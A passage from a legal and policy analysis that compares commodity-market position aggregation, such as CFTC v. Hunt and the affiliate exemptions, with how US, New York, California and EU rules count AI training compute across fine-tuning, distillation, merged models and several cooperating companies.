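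The Hunts argued that the CFTC had to prove they intended to influence prices or exceed the limit. The court found no such requirement in the statute and quoted a Senate report's statement that an excess position can be a violation "regardless of how or when or for what purpose" the trader created it. Two people who act in concert break the law as soon as their combined position exceeds the limit, even if each is below it.

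Chief Judge Markey, who sat on the same panel, accepted the finding of a violation only out of deference to the trial judge. He called the evidence of an agreement feeble. Some of the children had sold while their fathers were buying, and the employee had compiled the combined statements after the trades. He also objected that people cannot act in concert without knowing it, so the CFTC must prove at least some intent to coordinate. Otherwise, the agency could add up the positions of any two traders after the fact and declare a violation.

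Markey was right that an agreement requires some shared understanding, but this is compatible with the majority's main point. Under the statute, the CFTC has to prove that people traded together, not that they did so to escape the limit. Coordinated trading is easier to prove than the purpose behind a structured cash deposit, because it tends to leave evidence such as loans, shared brokers and joint accounts. The evidence against the Hunts was still weaker than the evidence in two earlier cases Markey cited. In *Kent v. Hardin* (1970), relatives agreed in a letter to trade identically. In *United States v. Cohen* (1971), a father held daily family meetings to give trading instructions and forged his sons' signatures.

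The Hunts had reported all their trades to the CFTC, so it didn't have to search for hidden contracts and only had to show that the reported positions belonged together. An authority enforcing a compute cap would have the same advantage only if developers had to report training runs well below the cap.

The trial judge had found a violation but refused to prohibit future ones or make the Hunts surrender their profits. The Seventh Circuit held that he should have issued an injunction, because the trading had been systematic and the Hunts still saw nothing wrong with it. It also ruled that a court may order traders to give up profits from an excess position, but it sent the issue back to the trial court because nobody had explained how to calculate the profits or who should receive them. Markey thought there were no profits to surrender, because the CFTC had conceded that the family's trading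 did not affect the price. By October 1977 the family's combined holdings were no longer above 3 million bushels, so there was no excess left to sell.

### Exemptions for firms that trade independently

An investor that owns 10% or more of a company, or even all of it, can leave out the company's contracts if the two really do trade independently. They must meet five conditions:

- neither knows the other's trading decisions;
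- they use trading systems that they developed separately;
- they have and enforce written procedures, including separate premises, that keep each from seeing the other's trades;
- they do not share employees who control trading decisions;
- their risk-management systems do not reveal one firm's trades or strategy to the people who control trading at the other.

The owner must also file a notice in which a senior officer certifies that the firms meet these conditions. The exemption takes effect as soon as the owner files, but the CFTC can ask for proof later and can suspend or end the exemption if the firms fail to comply. An owner that forgets to file has five business days to do so from when it notices, or should have noticed, the omission.

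In the example, an investor with three wholly owned companies could therefore keep 12,000 contracts if the companies met the conditions. But the exemption does not override the provision on identical strategies, so companies that run the same strategy for the same owner may still have to count their holdings together, even if they have never communicated.

Banks, insurers and fund operators have a similar exemption when they leave trading to an independent manager. They do not have to count the manager's contracts as their own, although the manager's total must stay within the limit. The exemption does not apply in the spot month for contracts that end in physical delivery.

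Another exemption covers firms that would risk breaking the law by sharing information about their positions. The owner must submit a legal memorandum explaining the risk and have no actual knowledge of the other firm's positions. The owner cannot rely on a law that serves as a means of evading the aggregation rule.

### The dispute over ownership

Companies had long objected that ownership is a poor sign of coordination. A pension fund may own a large part of an energy company without knowing what that company's traders do. Even a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary may leave the daily business to the subsidiary's managers.

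In 2013 the CFTC proposed to accept this argument for stakes of up to 50%. Majority owners would have had to apply for permission, and the CFTC would have had no deadline to decide. They would also have had to show, for example, that they did not have to include the subsidiary in their consolidated accounts. Companies called the procedure unworkable, and in 2015 the CFTC proposed letting every owner file the same simple notice. It adopted this approach in December 2016.

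The CFTC gave two main reasons. First, it expected firms that meet the conditions to be hardly more able to act together than two unrelated people. Second, adding up their contracts could be counterproductive, because a corporate group would have to monitor and coordinate trading across subsidiaries that had previously made their own decisions.

Others thought the exemption too generous. Senator Carl Levin warned that because notices took effect immediately, the CFTC could hardly check in time whether an owner's certification was true. He wanted to limit exemptions to stakes of up to 25% and require a review first. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy feared that owners would set up several subsidiaries to get round the limits. Occupy the SEC, an advocacy group, pointed out that an investment firm could also run its strategy through a fund in which it owned nothing.

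The CFTC replied that ownership would remain the "default requirement". An owner with 10% or more of a company must add the company's contracts to its own unless it can show that the two trade independently. If ownership did not count, officials would have to assess control for every trader, and some owners would influence trading in ways that are hard to prove.

Putting the burden on the owner is sensible, since the owner knows how its companies work. But a certificate and written procedures are weak evidence that traders at two desks never talk to each other. Levin's objection is most serious where a violation does lasting damage before anyone checks. That applies to a cap on training compute, so an exemption for affiliated AI developers would need a review before training began.

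### Staff relief in 2025 and 2026

Most of the dispute since 2016 has been over paperwork. The rule took effect in February 2017. Later that year, CFTC staff suspended parts of it through a no-action letter, promising not to recommend enforcement. According to their letters, they extended the relief for three years in 2019 and again in 2022, to August 2025.

According to a 2022 CFTC press release, the relief simplifies notices, loosens the definitions of the firms and managers that qualify for exemptions, and narrows the provision on identical strategies. Under the relief, certain owners do not have to file a notice on their own initiative. Accounts with identical strategies count together only if someone holds them to circumvent the limits, as the National Law Review reported when staff extended the relief in 2019.

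In June 2025 three trade associations asked for another extension. One of them, the asset managers' association MFA, argued that tracking positions across affiliates is complex and costly and brings little regulatory benefit. In their letter, published by MFA (2025), the associations also noted that CFTC staff had meant to use the previous extension to assess whether the relief hindered their surveillance.

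Staff agreed to the request in Letter 25-21, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements*. This time they set no expiry date. According to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief* (2025), the relief continues until the effective date or the compliance date of a future rule on the same subject, whichever is later. Section 150.4 was last amended in September 2024, and its text still contained the full requirements on 6 August 2026.

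The relief spares fund managers many filings about affiliates that pose no risk. But the CFTC no longer receives a routine list of the owners that claim independence, which makes false claims harder to spot. For accounts with identical strategies, officials now need evidence of purpose, whereas the 2016 rule required only a comparison of the strategies.

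## One developer, several training runs: what compute laws add together

Commodity regulators can add up soybean contracts, which are all the same size, but legislators who regulate AI training had to choose a unit. Most chose the model, and their laws differ mainly in how much of a model's earlier training counts toward its total.

### What each law counts

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order did not specify whether this total included fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller sets of selected material. No known model had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a paper by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos. President Trump revoked the order a few weeks later,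 before officials had to decide whether fine-tuning counted.

California's legislature passed a more detailed definition in 2024 in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. As Pistillo and Villalobos noticed, fine-tuning therefore mattered only if the starting model was already above the threshold. A developer could have done four training runs of 3 × 10^25 operations, each continuing from the previous run's weights. The first run would have been too small to be covered, and if the later runs counted as fine-tuning, each would have started from a model the bill did not cover. The bill would then not have covered the final model, even though its training used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total.

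California closed this gap in SB 53, signed in September 2025. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, but the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which the model's attempts at a task earn a score) or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. All four runs therefore count. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

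The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same 10^26 threshold with a cost condition of $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one) if the existing model was above the threshold and the new one cost more than $5 million in compute. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

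The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, consolidated to July 2026, *Article 51* applies this threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training. Officials presume that a model above it poses systemic risk. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as parts of the total, but refers only to activities "prior to deployment".

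The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover development after a model's first release, though a developer could have read that phrase as exempting it. Under section 2.2, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and all later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model. A provider therefore cannot restart the count by calling the next version a new model. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

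The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the only one of these rules that sets a true cap, limits pre-training to 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning to 10^23 FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold | What goes into the total | Clause against splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Training of any model; unclear whether fine-tuning counts | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Computation that adds to the model's capabilities, over its whole lifecycle | None, but the Commission can designate smaller models |
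| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training of the model; separate rule for distilled models | None |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 10^23 for fine-tuning | Each run | Yes, for chips |

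None of the enacted laws has an equivalent of Rule 801.90 in merger law. The closest substitute is the European Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. To use this power, officials need evidence of what the model can do, but not of why the developer trained it in a particular way. However, the provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. If a provider crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission, its duties date from the crossing and the Commission can fine it.

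### The three tax tests

Suppose a law set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP without defining which compute counts toward it, and an authority borrowed the tax courts' tests to decide whether to add the four runs together.

The binding-commitment test would almost never add a developer's separate training runs together. A company that plans four runs has not promised anyone that it will complete them, and it can stop after any of them. It may have signed long contracts for chips or electricity, but it could use both to train a different model. The test might combine the runs if an investor had agreed to pay for one specific model in four instalments.

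Under the interdependence test, the authority would ask whether the early runs would have been fruitless without the later ones. The fourth run depends on the first three because it starts from their weights, but the first does not depend on the fourth. A model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training can already write text and computer code, and its developer can sell access to it, so it resembles the plots in the estate example that were each a working farm. Technical records might sometimes show that an early run did depend on later ones. Engineers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of a run, so a run that stopped while the adjustments were still large was probably meant to continue.

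The end-result test is the most promising of the three. If the developer had a written plan for a model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the authority could count the runs together, whatever the reason for training in stages. But many developers have no such plan. An AI company nearly always hopes to improve its current model, and it may announce the next version long before deciding how much to train it. In *Klauer*, the Tax Court held that a hope of this kind was not enough. If an authority treated every product roadmap as a plan, it would count together almost everything a company did. If it required a plan with a fixed final size, companies would learn to avoid setting one.

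Developers also normally train in stages. A large run stops and restarts from checkpoints many times, so an authority that treated every restart as a new step would have to examine dozens of steps in a single project. Post-training follows pre-training and uses different data and methods, and engineers often settle its details only after seeing what the pre-trained model can do. The company then releases the model, learns from customers where it fails and trains it further. At each stage the developer has a good reason to stop and a real choice about whether to continue, and under the tax tests these facts keep steps separate.

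### An intent test for training runs

An intent test would exclude the developers who paused for ordinary reasons, but it would also leave many large models uncounted. The table compares it with the two more useful tax tests and with a lineage rule, under which the authority adds up all the training compute behind a model's weights. The binding-commitment test would not combine the runs in any of these cases.

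| Why there are four runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Interdependence? | End result? | Intent to escape? | Lineage total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer planned one large model and divided it to stay under the threshold | Probably not | Yes | Yes | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| The developer planned one large model, but its chips arrived in four batches | Probably not | Yes | No | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| The developer released each version and planned the next only after it sold well | No | No | No | 1.2 × 10^26 |
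| The developer trained four unrelated models from scratch | No | No | No | 3 × 10^25 each |

The final models in the first three cases could be identical. If officials want to know about a model because of what it may be able to do, they have the same reason to look at all three. The intent test covers only the first case, and only if the authority can prove that the developer split the work to avoid the threshold. A developer that did so can usually also point to a late delivery or a budget review to explain the split. Four runs are too few to show a pattern that would contradict that explanation.

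The test is better suited to setting penalties. A developer that miscounted its training compute and one that arranged its records to hide a run have both failed to notify, but only the second deserves a heavy fine. The authority can take its time and ask for internal messages when setting a fine, because it already knows that the model is above the threshold.

### The lineage rule

Under a lineage rule, the total for a model is the compute of its latest run plus the compute of every earlier run whose weights it inherited:

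lineage total = latest run + all distinct earlier runs behind its starting weights

In the example, the total is 3 × 10^25 FLOP after the first run, 6 × 10^25 after the second and 9 × 10^25 after the third. It passes 10^26 when the fourth run is one third complete. SB 53 and the EU guidelines count compute roughly this way when a single developer does all the training.

This is a relatedness test reduced to one question of fact. The authority needs to know only which weights each run started from and how many operations it used, not what anyone planned, whether the developer could have stopped, or why six months passed between two runs. A developer can also do the calculation before starting the next run, whereas nobody can be sure in advance how a court would apply the end-result test.

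The drawback of this certainty is that honest developers have to keep records of old runs, and they cross the threshold sooner. Crossing it doesn't mean they are accused of anything, though. The developer whose chips arrived late has the same duties as one that trained the same model in a single run, which is fair if the duties depend on the model.

The EU rules show how an authority can apply a running total before a model crosses the threshold. According to the European Commission, a provider should estimate the model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's lifecycle and notify within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. In the example, the developer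 would have to notify at the latest when it decided on the size of the fourth run.

The estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This margin is reasonable for a notification duty, since developers cannot measure every stage exactly. Under a cap, regulators would have to either tolerate some models that exceed it or make developers stop well short of the limit.

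### Merged and enlarged models

Developers sometimes train two copies of a model separately and then average their weights. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that are merged. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and each of two copies received another 2.5 × 10^25. Adding the totals of the two copies gives 1.7 × 10^26, but this counts the base twice. The merged model took only 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so a rule should state that the compute used to train a shared ancestor counts only once.

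Counting compute by lineage fails if the parts are never merged. A developer could train three specialised models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each and connect them with ordinary software that sends each question to the most suitable one. Customers would see one product trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but no single set of weights would have taken more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Many companies build products this way to save money. An authority could count the training compute of the whole product, but it would then have to decide when two models that exchange messages are parts of the same product.

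Developers can enlarge a trained model by adding new, untrained weights and continuing to train it. The enlarged model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch. The European Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer starts from, so the total includes the smaller model's training, but that total will still be lower than for a comparable model trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of the saving that range from 20% to 76%, and proposed lowering the threshold accordingly when a developer uses this technique. The American threshold would fall from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^25 if the authority wanted to allow for the largest savings.

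The estimates come from models that are tiny by today's standards, such as BERT-Base and GPT2-Medium, and the 76% figure comes from an image model. A stronger objection is that enlarging a model is only one of many ways to save compute. Better data and better algorithms also save it, and an authority that lowered the threshold for each of them would have to keep estimating how much compute every model would have needed with older methods. Adjusting the threshold for everyone would be simpler.

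Article 51 already lets the European Commission adjust the threshold, and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason. Such improvements would favor lowering it, but the Commission is under pressure to raise it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed 10^25 FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments.

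### The 15% line for fine-tuning

A strict lineage rule counts the compute from every small adjustment to a model. Pistillo and Villalobos considered this undesirable because fine-tuning is common and usually adds little compute. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning toward the American threshold only if it uses more than 15% as much compute as the original training.

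They derived the figure from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They estimated that an improvement has to reach about 2% before it stands out from random variation. The necessary increase in compute is then

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. In the example, the second run alone uses as much compute as the first, so it counts, as do the others.

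The 15% allowance covers all fine-tuning combined. A developer could train a model with just under 10^26 FLOP and add up to 15% without counting it, for a total of at most 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP. If each round had its own 15% allowance, based on the model's total compute at that point, five rounds could roughly double the total, because 1.15^5 is about 2.

It is less clear that 15% separates harmless from dangerous fine-tuning. The formula describes average prediction error, whereas fine-tuning often improves particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that training a model to reason often adds more capability per operation than other kinds of post-training.

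The EU guidelines have no such allowance for the original provider, whose fine-tuning counts from the first operation. This seems the better rule within one company, which already has the records and can easily add 1% to a total. That reasoning doesn't cover the people behind those 80,000 Llama versions. For companies that modify someone else's model, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of the original compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

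### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a new model (the student) starts from random weights and learns from text that an old model (the teacher) produced. Because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights, its lineage total is small, however much compute went into the teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. They suggest either applying the same duties to the student as to the teacher whenever the teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold for students tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

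The factor of ten is uncertain, partly because some of the evidence concerns the student model's size rather than the compute used to train it. In the only plotted comparison, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. For another student model, the cited reduction is fiftyfold. Passing the teacher model's duties on to the student avoids this problem, because the authority needs to know only which teacher the developer used. New York's legislature chose a version of this rule in June 2025, with a $5 million minimum that exempted small projects.

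The European Commission decided differently in Annex A.1 of the guidelines. A provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher, even if it trained the teacher itself. It must count the compute the teacher used to generate the student's training text, unless that text is publicly accessible. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating the text took 2 × 10^24, and training the student took 5 × 10^24. The student's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, although the two models together took 5.7 × 10^25.

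There are practical reasons for leaving some of this out. Public web pages contain a lot of text written by AI models, and a developer that collects them cannot tell which model wrote what. Counting all of a teacher's training compute for every student would also count the same operations 20 times if the teacher had 20 students. But neither reason applies to a developer that trains a private teacher to make one student. Epoch AI lists distillation among the compute-intensive techniques that directly affect capabilities and that policies based on training compute overlook.

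The developer may have separate duties for the teacher. According to the European Commission, the rules can apply to a model that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others. A developer could hardly sell the student without first using the teacher, but it is unclear whether that is enough to meet this condition.

### Discarded experiments

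Developers try many versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, argues in its *Issue Brief* that the compute used for discarded versions should not count, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. A lineage rule excludes this compute automatically, since an abandoned version has no descendants.

The argument is convincing for an experiment that taught engineers only that an idea does not work. It is weaker if a developer trains ten versions in parallel and keeps the best, because the other nine were part of the search. The European Commission accepts this reasoning for data. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because all were necessary for the selection. The Commission excludes experimental compute that improves the model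 only through lessons learnt by humans. Choosing the best of ten trained versions falls between these two cases, and the Commission's guidelines do not mention it.

Counting every experiment would be worse for honest developers, who would have to decide which of hundreds of small tests belonged to which model. A rule could instead count only versions that were each above a minimum size and shared a starting point and purpose with the final model. That would bring back some of the difficulties of the tax tests, but in far fewer cases.

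### Computing spent when the model is used

A developer can train a model with less compute and let it use more on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, where extra compute per answer keeps improving results for longer, using 100,000 to a million times the usual amount can replace a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase. They propose adding the equivalent training compute to the model's total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then count as a 10^26 FLOP model if it used about 1,000 times the usual compute per answer.

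They acknowledge that the expense of each answer limits this method, and that enforcement would be hard in mathematics and programming because regulators would have to consider so many small models. Timing is also a problem, because the developer or a customer can choose the amount of computation for each question long after training has ended. The same weights would be above the threshold for one question and below it for the next, so an authority could not classify the model at release. Limits on how a model may be used, or tests of what it can do with a large computing budget, suit this problem better than a lineage total.

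The EU guidelines count the computation used to run a model only if the output feeds back into training. For example, the operations used to generate an answer count if the answer is private training material, but not if it is for a customer.

| Technique | Proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos | EU guidelines of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute in total | Count all of it when the same provider does it |
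| Distillation | Apply the teacher's duties to the student, or lower the threshold tenfold | Count the generation of private training text, but not the teacher's training |
| Enlarging a model | Lower the threshold to reflect savings of 20–76% | Count the smaller model's training, with no adjustment for savings |
| More computation per answer | Convert it into training compute and add it | Do not count it, unless the answers become private training material |

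The Commission specified which compute to add together, at least for fine-tuning and enlarged models. It did not adopt the proposals to correct for efficiency, which would have replaced the count of actual operations with an estimate of how many a less efficient developer would have needed.

### Should the count ever start again?

Without a reset, a lineage total can only grow. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP every year to keep it up to date on news and new laws. After ten years the total reaches 10^26 FLOP, although the model may be little better at anything dangerous than it was at release. The updates may also have overwritten much of the early training that still counts toward the total.

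The safest point to reset the compute count is when a developer starts a new model from random weights, because it then gives up what it gained from the earlier training, except for what it recovers through distillation. If the count instead resets after a certain number of years, the developer keeps the weights and only has to wait.

A law could also let the developer show that its model is less capable than the compute total suggests. Under the AI Act, a provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue, for instance with benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the provider must notify again when the relevant facts change substantially. The developer that updates its model with news could use this procedure,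 and the authority would keep the full compute count in case the model later improved.

An international cap has to restart the count in some way for existing models. Many were trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, so a strict lineage rule at that level would prohibit even the smallest correction to them. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows such work by setting a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning. If that limit applied to each run separately, however, twelve runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would add 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP to a model, more than the cap on pre-training. The limit should therefore apply to the total fine-tuning of a model since the treaty took effect. The draft's reporting duty would help enforce this, because states must report runs at 10^22 FLOP, well below the size of these runs.

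A fixed time window would replace the open-ended total with the compute used in, say, the last 12 months. Suppose each of the four runs takes a month and a new one starts every seven months. Any 12-month period then contains at most two runs, so the highest total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer never crosses the threshold. A 24-month window would include all four, which span 22 months. The developer could respond by waiting longer between runs, but it would have to sell an older model in the meantime. That is a considerable disadvantage in a field where a two-year-old model is far behind, though a developer that cares more about the finished weights than about sales might accept it.

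An advantage of a window over lineage is that, if it covers everything a developer trains in the period, it counts the teacher, the three specialised models and the discarded versions, whether or not they share any weights. But it also counts unrelated models, such as one for weather and one for translation, so many ordinary companies would exceed the threshold. That might be acceptable if companies only had to file a short report on how much they had trained, which officials could use to decide which cases to ask about. A window would be a poor basis for a cap, because a company could use up its allowance on harmless models and then have to wait until the next period to train another.

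## Several companies, one model: common control and joint action

A lineage rule lets an authority calculate how much compute went into a model, but the authority still has to decide who must report the model if several companies trained it. A model's total compute can exceed the threshold even if each company used less compute than the threshold. A law that places duties only on developers above the threshold may then apply to none of them.

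### Four ways to share the training

In each of the following arrangements, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the finished model takes 1.2 × 10^26.

A parent company owns two subsidiaries. One trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other continues from the same weights with another 6 × 10^25. A common-control test adds together the compute from both runs, and the authority can prove common control from share registers and the group's accounts. It doesn't need to prove joint action, though it probably could, since both subsidiaries answer to the same parent.

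Three AI companies could each own a third of a joint venture and take turns training a model for it to sell, each using 4 × 10^25 FLOP on its own machines. Each company owns less than 50% of the venture, so none controls it under merger law's 50% test, just as no partner controlled Beazer's partnership. Even the 10% test from commodity law would not add the three runs together, because the companies own shares in the venture and not in one another. However, they are acting in concert, and there is likely to be good evidence of this, because companies that share the cost of a model need a written agreement on who pays, who trains and who receives the weights.

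Suppose a client does 7 × 10^25 FLOP of a model's training and hires a contractor to do the remaining 5 × 10^25. The two have no common owner, but their contract is an express agreement. Invoices and records of who held the weights at each stage would show how much of the training each did.

Finally, a developer publishes a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Three unrelated companies then train it further, one after another, with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, and each publishes its version for anyone to use. Only the lineage rule adds these runs together. To prove joint action, the authority would need evidence like that in *CFTC v. Hunt*, such as shared money or an advance plan for who would train which stage. Using the same public model would not be enough, just as reading the same harvest forecast would not prove that traders acted together.

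| Arrangement | Common control | Acting in concert | Lineage | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two subsidiaries of one parent | Adds the runs | Adds the runs | Adds the runs | Share registers, instructions from the parent |
| Joint venture with three equal owners | Does not | Adds the runs | Adds the runs | The venture agreement |
| Client and contractor | Does not | Adds the runs | Adds the runs | The contract, invoices, custody of the weights |
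| Unrelated developers of a public model | Does not | Does not, without an agreement | Adds the runs | Records of the weights each developer started from |

The lineage rule gives the same total in every arrangement, so it is the best of the three for classifying the model. It is less helpful for assigning responsibility, because in the last arrangement the company that takes the model over the threshold did only a sixth of the training.

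### New York and California combine revenue, not compute

The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 threshold. An affiliate is a person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

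The Act counts affiliates only when measuring revenue. A developer is a large frontier developer, with additional duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The compute threshold does not mention affiliates. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original Act defined large developers by compute, and the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 also includes affiliates in that test. Like the New York Act, SB 53 covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

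The two subsidiaries could therefore argue that neither has used 10^26 operations, and that the legislature would have mentioned affiliates in the compute threshold if it had wanted to include them. New York's attorney general could reply that the parent company is itself a frontier developer, because it initiated the training and intended from the start to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The attorney general could also argue that the subsidiaries count as one person, because the Act's definition of a person includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert".

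The argument about the parent seems stronger because it relies directly on the definition of a frontier developer. The phrase about acting in concert comes at the end of a general list of legal forms, and a court might hesitate to find an aggregation rule there. But if a court accepted that reading, New York would have something close to commodity law's rule on agreements, and it would also cover the contractor and the joint venture.

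The contractor's client is like the parent in that it initiated the training. A contractor that did all the training might also be a frontier developer, because it "has trained" the model. Both companies would then be responsible to the state, instead of neither. A cloud company that only supplies the machines is different. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

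New York's rule works least well for successive developers of a public model. The Act counts the original training run and any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is unclear whether this includes an original run by somebody else. Even if it does, there could be a frontier model with no frontier developer, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute that person has used, and none of the four companies has used 10^26 operations.

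The revenue test also has a weakness. A joint venture that trains the whole model itself is clearly a frontier developer, but a new venture has no revenue. If none of its owners controls it, they are not its affiliates, and their revenue does not count even if each earns billions. Beazer's partnership failed to meet a size test for much the same reason. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek the Act's civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, only from them. To add up the owners' revenue, the state would have to argue that they form a group acting in concert.

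New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) will require large frontier developers to tell the state who owns them. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years, while a publicly traded company need only list owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. Officials could use these lists to find companies with a common owner. But two subsidiaries that each consider themselves below the compute threshold would not file a statement, so the lists would miss the companies that a common-control test is meant to find.

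### The EU looks at who sells the model

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A client that sells a model trained by a contractor under the client's own name is therefore the provider. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* reads the draft guidelines as confirming that the contractor is not a provider. The contractor's work still counts toward the compute total, because the final guidelines include any development on the provider's behalf.

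When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, although the consortium itself may be the provider. Officials decide case by case. This rule gives the Commission one organisation to deal with and counts all the training compute together, but the members could choose a coordinator with little money and little influence over the others.

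The Act's definition of a provider does not mention affiliates. Whether the two subsidiaries' runs are counted together therefore depends on whether one was working on behalf of the other, or both on behalf of a parent that sells the model. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online interface and never receives a copy. Records of who had access to the weights could therefore be better evidence than share registers. However, two equal partners who each work for themselves are not obviously acting on each other's behalf, even if they have agreed on everything.

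A more basic problem, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), is that the Act does not clearly define a model, so it can be uncertain whether a modified model is a new one and which company bears the duties. The Commission has tried to settle this with a numerical threshold for changes made by an unrelated company.

### The one-third rule

According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

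If the original model does not pose systemic risk, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need only cover the modification. If it does, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says that companies making many small changes to a model should keep a running total of the compute they use, because together the changes might create a new model. Two rounds of fine-tuning that each use 20% of the original compute would add up to 40%, which is over one third. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third rule applies only to outsiders, not to the model's original developer.

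If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third criterion with a fixed amount. That amount is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

### A modification that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP

Suppose that a developer publishes a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took

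6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7.5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the EU threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk. An unrelated company trains the model on about 2.1 trillion more tokens, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and sells the result. The modified model has a total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is above the threshold.

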